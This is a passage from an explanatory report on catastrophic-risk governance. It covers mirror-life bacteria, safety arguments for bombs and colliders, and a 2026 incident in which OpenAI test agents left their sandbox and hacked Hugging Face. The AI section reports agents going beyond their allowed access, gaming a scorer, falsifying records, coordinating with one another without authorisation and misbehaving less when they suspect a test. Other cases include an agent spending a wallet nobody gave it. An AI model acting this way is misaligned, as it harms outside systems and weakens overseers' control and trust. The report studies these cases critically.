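| Phages could not infect mirror bacteria | Phages depend on machinery in the host that reads only one handedness | Little that anyone disputes |
| Immune systems would respond weakly | Mirror proteins resist cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies | The response to a whole cell, including its sugars and fats |
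| Most antibiotics would fail | Mirror versions of four approved drugs had little effect on ordinary bacteria | Most other drugs |
| Mirror bacteria could grow in nature | Many ordinary bacteria can live on nutrients without handedness | Whether mirror bacteria could compete in real soil, water or bodies |

Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who helped lead the group, told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that mirror bacteria's resistance to phages was "absolutely 100 percent sure". The other predictions are less certain.

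The antibiotic result comes from *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, by Kleinman and colleagues. They tested mirror-image drugs on ordinary bacteria to infer how ordinary drugs would act on mirror bacteria. The two cases are reflections of each other, so both drugs should work or both should fail. One reviewer called this a reasonable substitute but still an inference, and pointed out that some mirror-image peptides (short chains of amino acids) do kill ordinary bacteria.

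The same researchers found that mirror peptides could provoke strong antibody responses when attached to an ordinary carrier protein and given with an immune stimulant. This supports Hand's view that the weak point in the immune response comes before antibody production. It also suggests that a vaccine might be possible, although the researchers did not test whether the antibodies would help kill bacteria.

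According to AAI, some natural defences might still work because they are less sensitive to handedness. These include one branch of the complement system, a set of blood proteins that attack microbes, and some of the body's antimicrobial peptides. Even so, *Innate immune responses to mirror molecules* (Sweere, 2026) suggests that infections might resemble those in people with severe immune deficiencies, who can become very ill despite treatment.

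The ecological prediction is harder to check. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026) used mathematical models of competition for food, some of which included predators or immune cells, and concluded that ecological conditions would "strongly limit" an invasion. Agashe, Binder and colleagues (2026) noted in *Comment on "Ecological constraints to mirror life"* that many of the models assume mirror and ordinary bacteria die at the same rate.

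An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that ordinary bacteria in a pond grow at a rate of 1.0 per day, lose 0.2 to water flowing out and lose 0.8 to phages and protists, so their numbers stay level. Mirror bacteria find less food and grow at only 0.4. Their numbers then change each day at a rate of

with the same losses: 0.4 − 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6

with no losses to phages or protists: 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2

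In the first case they die out. In the second, their numbers double about every three and a half days, although they are much worse at feeding.

In models that include a predator that attacks only ordinary bacteria, mirror bacteria can invade. The modellers thought this would happen mainly in damaged ecosystems or where predators had unusually strong control. Agashe and colleagues replied that phages and predators are often the main causes of bacterial death in healthy soil and surface water. Agashe and colleagues are right about what the models show, but nobody has measured how poorly a mirror bacterium would feed in a real environment, so the models cannot predict how likely an invasion would be.

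The only direct test would require a mirror bacterium. Adamala and colleagues oppose making even a weakened one in a secure laboratory, because accidents happen in such laboratories, the organism might evolve to overcome its weaknesses, and other people could remove the safeguards once someone had shown the cell could be made.

### What scientists and funders have agreed

There is wide agreement that, on present evidence, nobody should make a mirror bacterium. After a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers backed a statement to this effect. Think Global Health reported that, as far as its contributors knew, all research aimed at making one had stopped.

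The Institut Pasteur in Paris and the University of Manchester held meetings on the subject in 2025. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a two-day workshop that September. *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the Academies' record of the workshop, reports that one participant said significant evidence for judging the threat was lacking, and that another thought it too early to choose measures to reduce the risk. The record does not represent a consensus or the Academies' own position.

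The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit organisation that grew out of the group behind the warning, sponsors much of this discussion. It requested and paid for the Academies' workshop, and it provides staff support for a group that the Carnegie Endowment has convened to recommend policies for preventing mirror life. The meetings needed funding, and the workshop included critics, but fewer institutions took up the question independently than the number of venues suggests.

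The decisions so far have little legal force:

| Body | Decision | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Several American funders, including the Sloan Foundation | Will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror organisms | Researchers using their grants |
| UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse | Nobody, as far as a ban is concerned |
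| UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium | Nobody |
| UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Warned in March 2026 that the ability to make mirror life was growing | Nobody |

The funders' decisions may matter more than this suggests, because the work would be expensive. The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate that making mirror life within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. Few laboratories could attempt that without a large grant. But the UN board expects the cost to fall, and a government that wanted mirror bacteria could fund the work itself.

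*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), published by RAND in July, calls for countries to act before the first mirror organism exists, since that may be the last point at which prevention is possible. It recommends that the United States work closely with China, conduct research openly and promise not to make mirror life even if it suspects others of trying. A country gains little from matching a rival's mirror bacterium if the organism would endanger both countries. Secret defensive work could look like a weapons programme and encourage others to start one.

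Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, told the Academies' workshop that there was no means of enforcing the moratorium UNESCO's committee had in mind. She also criticised moratoria that do not say what would end them. In 2015 the organisers of a summit on human genome editing called for a pause until there was "societal consensus", but they did not define the term, and Charo regarded the pause as a disguised ban.

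Her criticism also applies to mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues would reconsider if compelling evidence showed that mirror life posed no extraordinary danger, but they do not say how much evidence would be enough. Experiments with mirror molecules could reveal a strong immune response, which would weaken the case for a ban, but not how a whole organism would behave in a forest or an ocean. The pause may be permanent in practice, which some of its supporters would prefer.

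### Is the alarm exaggerated or too early?

David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, thinks the *Science* article gave an "inflated view" of the danger. In BBC Science Focus's "Mirror life is a very, very bad idea" (2026), he argues that some mirror peptides have provoked strong immune responses in animals. He adds that several common antibiotics do not depend on handedness, and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. He thinks drug-resistant pathogens are a much greater threat.

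The evidence from peptides is a good reason to do more immune experiments. New antibiotics would be less reassuring, because they could be used to treat patients but not every wild plant and animal. Hanks quotes the technical report's conclusion that releasing mirror phages to attack the bacteria had "little realistic prospect" of averting the harm.

Another objection is that a whole mirror bacterium might provoke a stronger immune response than its proteins would alone, because of its glycans, the complex sugars on the surfaces of cells. The handedness of glycans varies more in nature than that of proteins or DNA, and immune systems already recognise both forms. This objection is particularly useful because researchers can test it without making anything that reproduces. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, is offering grants for such work.

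Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, expects mirror bacteria to compete poorly and thinks the warning is premature. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, he compares the warning to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. *Mirror Life* (2025), a post on Stephen Turner's blog, argues more broadly that imagined disasters, including those feared from recombinant DNA, have repeatedly led to calls for bans, while the actual results were mostly beneficial.

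These historical comparisons have limits, because the first bad result with mirror bacteria might be impossible to reverse. People could limit the damage from transistors and cybercrime as it appeared. Biologists learned that recombinant bacteria were mostly harmless by growing them, first under strict containment and then under looser rules.

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China makes the most detailed case against early restrictions. Zhu (2025) wrote in *Nature* that his group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest reported. Biologists cannot yet build even an ordinary self-reproducing cell from ready-made parts. Dozens of mirror molecules are already under development as drugs because they last longer in the body and provoke milder immune responses than ordinary ones. Mirror sugar tastes sweet but provides no calories, and mirror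 enzymes might break down plastic without decaying quickly.

Zhu says that a ban on making dangerous organisms should be uncontroversial, and Adamala and colleagues recommend no new limits on most research with mirror molecules. The two sides are closer than the title of Zhu's article, *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, suggests. They disagree mainly about how soon to impose controls and how close research should get to a living cell before the controls apply.

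### Where permitted work should end

The sharpest dispute is over mirror ribosomes, which are mirror-image versions of the structures that make proteins in every cell. Zhu's group has been trying to make a simplified one since 2016 because it could produce mirror drugs much faster than chemical methods. Adamala and others would stop short of making one because they think a working mirror ribosome would remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Zhu replies that his simplified version would make only short proteins and would be very far from a living organism.

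People's views on making a mirror ribosome do not always match how dangerous they think mirror life is. Ellington, who ranked mirror life about 382nd among threats to humanity, said at the Academies' workshop that making a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience would prefer that nobody made one, but could accept it if researchers never put it into a cell.

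Adamala and colleagues also propose preventing anyone from making a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They suggest monitoring purchases of mirror DNA components. One proposal would let companies sell mirror DNA containing a few genes but not a large part of a genome, though someone would have to set the limit.

Zhu proposes that governments wait to write rules for mirror cells until someone first assembles an ordinary self-reproducing cell from biological parts. Mirror cells would still be much harder to make at that point. Unlike the moratorium, this plan has a clear trigger, but it relies on having enough time between the first ordinary cell and the first mirror cell to negotiate treaties and pass laws. Kalra and colleagues doubt that there would be reliable warning signs. Sebastian Oehm, who works on mirror proteins and co-wrote the *Science* article, argues against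 drawing the line just before the disaster, because crossing it even slightly would then be dangerous.

A sensible compromise would be to ban deliberate attempts to make mirror cells now and review the rules for everything else at Zhu's checkpoint. Fady has asked for something close to this ban, and said in early 2026 that he was disappointed that no major scientific body had declared such a moratorium.

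### When a trial could be irreversible

Physicists faced a similar problem in 1942, when some of those planning the atomic bomb wondered whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to set off more fusion and burn the whole atmosphere. A small trial could not settle the question, because they feared the effects of a very large explosion.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They compared the energy fusion would add to a region of hot air with the energy the region would lose as radiation. The losses were greater at every temperature, so the reaction should die out. But they acknowledged that their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory experimental foundations, and they called further work "highly desirable". The United States had already exploded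 three atomic bombs in the air in 1945 and tested more in 1946.

The calculation was right, but a later error shows why the caution was reasonable. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing.

Particle colliders raised new fears, including that a collision might create a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth. Physicists reviewed the risks before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York in 2000, and again for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. They had evidence that the bomb's designers lacked, because cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years. The Geneva collider's 2008 safety review estimated that cosmic rays had already produced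 the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's full research programmes on Earth.

This argument has a gap, because anything a cosmic ray creates would probably fly straight through the Earth, whereas a collider might create something slow enough to stay. Physicists therefore also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which have survived for a very long time and are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes of the dangerous kind. This second argument helps because it does not assume that the Earth would stop what cosmic rays create.

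Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this kind of reasoning in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). A safety argument may conclude that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion, but that figure applies only if the argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. The second half of the sum covers flaws in the theory, the model or the calculation. Suppose that one such argument in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and that the disaster would have a one in 10,000 chance of happening if this one did. These figures are invented, but they give

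P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁷

or about one in 10 million, which is 100 times the original estimate. Nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. A more precise calculation that reduced the first figure to one in a trillion would hardly change the total, just as adding identical relays does little for a shutdown system with a common-cause failure. A second, independent argument would help much more. If it also had a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, both would fail together only once in a million.

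For mirror bacteria, the main published argument is that they would be dangerous, and that argument may be flawed too. Suppose a sceptic thinks it has only a 5 per cent chance of being right, and that if it is right, an escape would cause a global disaster half the time. Even if an escape would otherwise be harmless, the chance of disaster would be

0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

or one in 40. To justify making the organism, it is not enough to show that the warning is probably wrong. Someone would need strong grounds for thinking it almost certainly wrong, and the objections so far do not provide them.

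Mirror bacteria also lack the kind of natural evidence of safety that cosmic rays provide for colliders. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* treats the absence of mirror organisms as a sign that they could not persist among ordinary life. Agashe and colleagues reply that they are probably absent because evolution has no way to produce them. This explanation seems more likely. Zhu raises the possibility that mirror organisms have always existed unnoticed. Finding some living harmlessly in soil would be the best reassurance available, because it would provide such natural evidence.

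The formula could be misused to ban almost anything, because any safety argument might be wrong. Zhu warns that restricting research because of such distant possibilities would also justify restrictions across chemistry, physics and computer science. Whether a ban is justified depends on what people would give up. Adamala and colleagues judge the benefits of mirror bacteria to be small, since chemists can make mirror molecules in other ways, so people would lose little from a ban even if the danger proved imaginary. Banning mirror molecules, however, would delay useful drugs to prevent a harm that the molecules cannot cause by themselves. A mirror ribosome is a harder case because, although it could not multiply on its own and a laboratory could destroy it, people would still know how to make one.

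## AI agents that leave their test environment

Companies were already selling AI agents when the risk of agents leaving their test environment became hard to ignore, whereas nobody has made a mirror bacterium yet and biologists can still decide not to make one. In July 2026, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing the agents' hacking skills, and nobody had told them to attack a real company.

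### How a test reaches real systems

Developers test new models partly to learn what damage the models could do. In a cybersecurity test, they put an agent in an isolated workspace called a sandbox and give it a goal, such as breaking into a practice program and retrieving a secret code. They often switch off some of the safeguards in the customer version, because they learn little about a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack.

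An accident can start with a fault as small as a broken task. If the intended route to the code does not work, an agent that keeps trying may look for another. Its instructions, the sandbox's isolation, the monitoring and the staff who answer alerts should each stop it before it reaches someone else's computers.

Large tests strain these safeguards. Suppose that each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, and that a developer runs 10,000 of them independently. The chance that at least one gets out is

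1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.63

If the agents can also exchange messages, one that finds a way out can share it with the rest. The odds are hypothetical, but OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in July.

### Warnings before 2026

Researchers had known for years about reward hacking, in which AI systems find unintended ways to score well. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes an example from about a decade earlier, when a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race.

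OpenAI's 2024 system card for its o1 model describes a closer precedent. In a hacking test, the practice target failed to start, and the model obtained the code by gaining access to the machine that hosted the test. OpenAI called the behaviour benign, but noted that the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that models cheated on tests even when they had written in their reasoning that users would not want them to.

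Specialists therefore knew that a single agent might exceed its permitted limits when given an impossible task. They had much less reason to expect hundreds of agents to organise themselves. OpenAI describes the July break-in as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

### The break-in

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and has to use that weakness to retrieve a code called a flag. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

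| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a message asking other agents for a missing file |
| Late May | An internal team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to similar activity in ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
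| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain access to the internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to connect its agents with the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

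OpenAI had three chances to stop this before the end of the first week of July. Responders had found the message board in June, yet OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not realise that it existed or why it mattered. They repaired the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the tests two days later. The repairs treated the problem as a security flaw and did not address the agents' persistence, which had led them to find the flaw and soon led them to find others. A milder version of the accident had already happened and the people in charge had not learned enough from it, as at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island.

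On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

At OpenAI's invitation, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents assigned tasks to others, many of which accepted them. According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code.

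About 95 per cent of the agents used an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, with some of its safeguards off. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data, and Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets.

### What the agents were after

In its first statement, *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been looking for solutions to the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, however, the agents already knew how to produce the correct flag for any task, having worked this out within hours of setting up the message board. But they had also read in the published description of ExploitGym that a correct flag is not enough and that the agent must have used the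 intended weakness. Most of their later work, including the attack, went into learning how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

The scoring program in OpenAI's version never made that check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

The investigators had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. The agents' reasons included learning about the scorer or gaining access to it in 97 cases, and finding solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. About 60 per cent seemed mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 per cent in solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely, and the two aims overlap, so the figures are better evidence that both aims mattered than of exactly how many agents favoured each.

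If agents were only looking for answers, developers could protect the answers better. But agents trying to understand the scorer may search anywhere that might hold a clue, and many of these had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help. Fortune (2026) quotes Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That is some reassurance about intent, but the company still has to rebuild any servers that were taken over.

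Impossible tasks made matters worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned on the message board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved. Agents with larger budgets for reasoning were also more likely to use the board. Giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task cannot be done might remove much of the pressure, though it would not help with an agent that wrongly thinks success is still possible.

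Better instructions alone seem unlikely to keep agents inside their test environment. The agents had instructions to use only the intended weakness, and they often acknowledged in their reasoning that they were breaking the rules, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server", not Hugging Face's systems.

### What the investigators could not establish

The attack faded mainly because a large share of the agents stopped at once, at about 01:30 on 12 July, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as its most important coordinators. Nobody has explained why they stopped, though Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. It is unclear how much further the attack would have gone if the first group had kept running.

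The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. Most were far too long for a person to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although it was one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators did not catch it lying but could not rule that out. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that agents had deliberately falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find.

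OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry, which covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Almost all the evidence came from 7 to 13 July. The investigators could not run the main model. They did not examine how its behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards were adequate, or the later attack on OpenAI's own network, in which agents gained full control of a research cluster on 19 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say the text indicates any removal that was important to their conclusions.

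The agreement still gave outsiders far more evidence than they would otherwise have had, and they corrected OpenAI's first account of the motive. But their report cannot show that the July attack was an isolated case. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones.

### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had stopped all work with the internal model by 25 July. It also cut its test environments off from most of the internet. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog *thezvi*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had paused training of its next major model, Astra, for two weeks and had put a larger training run on hold until new safeguards were ready.

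These interim measures were stricter than those in most of the earlier cases. No regulator closed the reactors operating in 1971, and other carbon dioxide pipelines kept running after the Satartia rupture. The measures were also short-lived, and by mid-October GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's flagship product.

The main long-term measure is monitoring by AI systems, which read agents' reasoning and actions as the agents work and alert staff to signs of trouble. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI says this monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but the test was favourable because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with the July attack in mind. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal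 monitoring, and METR reports that they found a number of new vulnerabilities.

People also have to act on alerts. OpenAI received one on 27 June, and its staff let the test continue. The new rule about pausing addresses this failure more directly than better detection does.

### Late disclosures

In early September, outside researchers reported finding about 17,000 posts by AI agents on a German wiki for software developers that had been almost unused for a decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. OpenAI also promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. Later that month, it disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026).

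By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, an agent in a test made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it. In its reasoning, the agent first questioned whether this was allowed, then described the money as "effectively abandoned".

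OpenAI often did not know what its agents had done, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission knew about the semiscale results it withheld from Congress in 1971. The total of 19 therefore depends on how thoroughly OpenAI has searched its old records. This makes it a poor guide to how common such behaviour is, since a company that searched less would find fewer cases and look safer.

Delays in reporting incidents also leave victims unable to protect themselves. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and that the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

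### Reporting duties and lawsuits

Two sets of reporting rules already existed, but neither fits these incidents well. OpenAI has signed a European Union code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that a wiki full of agents' messages does not clearly count as either.

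California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Most parts of the definition require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. A company could argue that a break-in with no injuries falls outside the definition.

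*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven choices in designing a reporting system, including who must report, what counts as an incident, whether near misses count and how the rules are enforced. OpenAI made most of these choices itself when it wrote its framework. Its public reports are useful, but the company can change the rules when they become inconvenient.

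Two members of the US House of Representatives, one from each party, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the break-in, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The o1 incident and the alerts in May and June seem likely to help California's case, because they make it harder to argue that nobody could have expected an agent to leave its test.

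The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, Reuters reported on 4 December, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that agents had left test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), some lawyers argue that EU law exempts this kind of testing as research. If they are right, the law applies to a model once it is on sale but not during testing, when its developer switches off the safeguards.

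### Three dismissals

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

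The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show whose account is right. Even if a company has good reasons to protect its secrets, its staff may still conclude that talking to outsiders is dangerous. That would be a loss whatever OpenAI intended, because outside investigators depend on candid staff. Wijk and colleagues interviewed nine OpenAI researchers at some length and relied on them to explain how the company had assembled the data.

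### Why training might produce such agents

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task and makes the model more likely to repeat the behaviour that led to them. If the scoring program fails to detect that an agent cheated, it rewards the cheating. OpenAI found cases of this while training its internal model. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. During one of the training runs, agents also became more likely to probe off-limits parts of their environment.

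This is good evidence that training made the July behaviour more likely, but it doesn't show whether the model had learned a collection of tricks or a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Developers can block tricks one at a time, but a general habit would carry over to new situations. Developers can rarely tell the two apart from behaviour in ordinary tasks, because the grader usually rewards what the user wants.

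In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes it followed. Later versions followed the grader's wishes more often.

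The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can teach a model to tailor its behaviour to its grader. It covers one run of an older model that had no safety training, which makes the effect easier to see but less typical of commercial models.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

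Suppose, in an example not taken from the paper, that a developer can run 10,000 training attempts. If they all involve one kind of task, a trick that works only on that kind of task could earn a reward up to 10,000 times. If the developer divides them equally among 100 kinds of task, each such trick could earn a reward at most 100 times, while working out what the grader rewards could still earn a reward up to 10,000 times.

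Training a model on varied tasks does not necessarily teach it to cheat, because doing what the user asked also works across many tasks. The result depends largely on how often graders reward cheating. The prediction that varied training leads to cheating is still awkward for developers, who have good reason to vary training because they want models that can handle unfamiliar work.

Reward-seeking explains only part of what happened in July. It fits the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. But to help others learn, some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation came from training in which agents were supposed to work together. If so, developers would have to correct the graders and also teach agents when to refuse requests from other agents.

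### Tests that the model recognises

One measure suggests rapid improvement. Anthropic tests its Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and counts how often they use credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reports the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside resources |
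|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, separately tested an early version. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the institute reports that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

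If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured rate is an average of two different rates:

measured rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, a is how often it misbehaves in those, and b is how often it misbehaves in the rest. The rate in real use may be closer to b. Take the extreme case in which the model never misbehaves when suspicious, and borrow the institute's 96 per cent for s:

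0.031 = 0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × b, so b ≈ 0.78

If the model suspected a test in 96 per cent of cases and misbehaved only in the others, a measured rate of 3.1 per cent would mean that it misbehaved in 78 per cent of those others. A low measured rate therefore does not by itself rule out frequent misbehaviour when the model suspects nothing. The 78 per cent is not an estimate, because the 96 per cent comes from a different test and a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does.

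There are two reasons to doubt that suspicion of being tested explains the whole improvement. First, Opus 5.5 scored almost as well as Mythos 5.2, which is evidence against that explanation if Opus 5.5 was among the models that voiced suspicion less often. Second, knowing about a test does not always make agents behave better. The agents in July knew they were being tested, and their efforts to pass led to the attack.

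Anthropic could publish a separate misbehaviour rate for scenarios in which the model voiced no suspicion of being tested, though there might be too few of them for a precise estimate. If the model voiced no suspicion in 40 of 1,000 scenarios and behaved well in all 40, the true misbehaviour rate in such scenarios could still be as high as 7.5 per cent (3 ÷ 40), with 95 per cent confidence. A model may also suspect a test without saying so. Records of real use would avoid some of these problems if monitoring catches most misbehaviour.

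### What would settle the matter

In October METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

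These criticisms imply a demanding standard for closure. A developer would need evidence of safety that still held for a much more capable model. It would also have to show that its tests can detect misbehaviour, for example by having outsiders train a model to misbehave covertly and checking whether the tests expose it. Outsiders would need to see the withheld examples and measure how much misbehaviour the monitoring misses. Someone would also have to set an acceptable rate in advance, as the NRC did for failed shutdowns.

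METR agreed mostly because of the models' limits, which change with each release. In November Anthropic again rated the risk as low for its new Mythos 5.2, which METR's October review did not cover.

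## Whether reactor-style risk assessment works for laboratories and AI

Anthropic described the risk from its models as low, whereas a reactor regulator would have wanted a numerical estimate and a limit to compare it with. Between 2014 and 2016, scientists tried to produce such estimates for laboratory work on dangerous viruses, and their dispute gives some idea of how well this method works outside engineering.

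### The bird flu experiments

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta about a modified H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets, which virologists often use as stand-ins for people. About 60 per cent of people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the natural virus rarely passed from person to person. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached the same general conclusion with a different experiment.

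The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended against publishing the two papers because someone might use the details to make a weapon. In early 2012, influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on such experiments. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* reports that the pause lasted more than eight months. The board later changed its advice, and both papers appeared that year.

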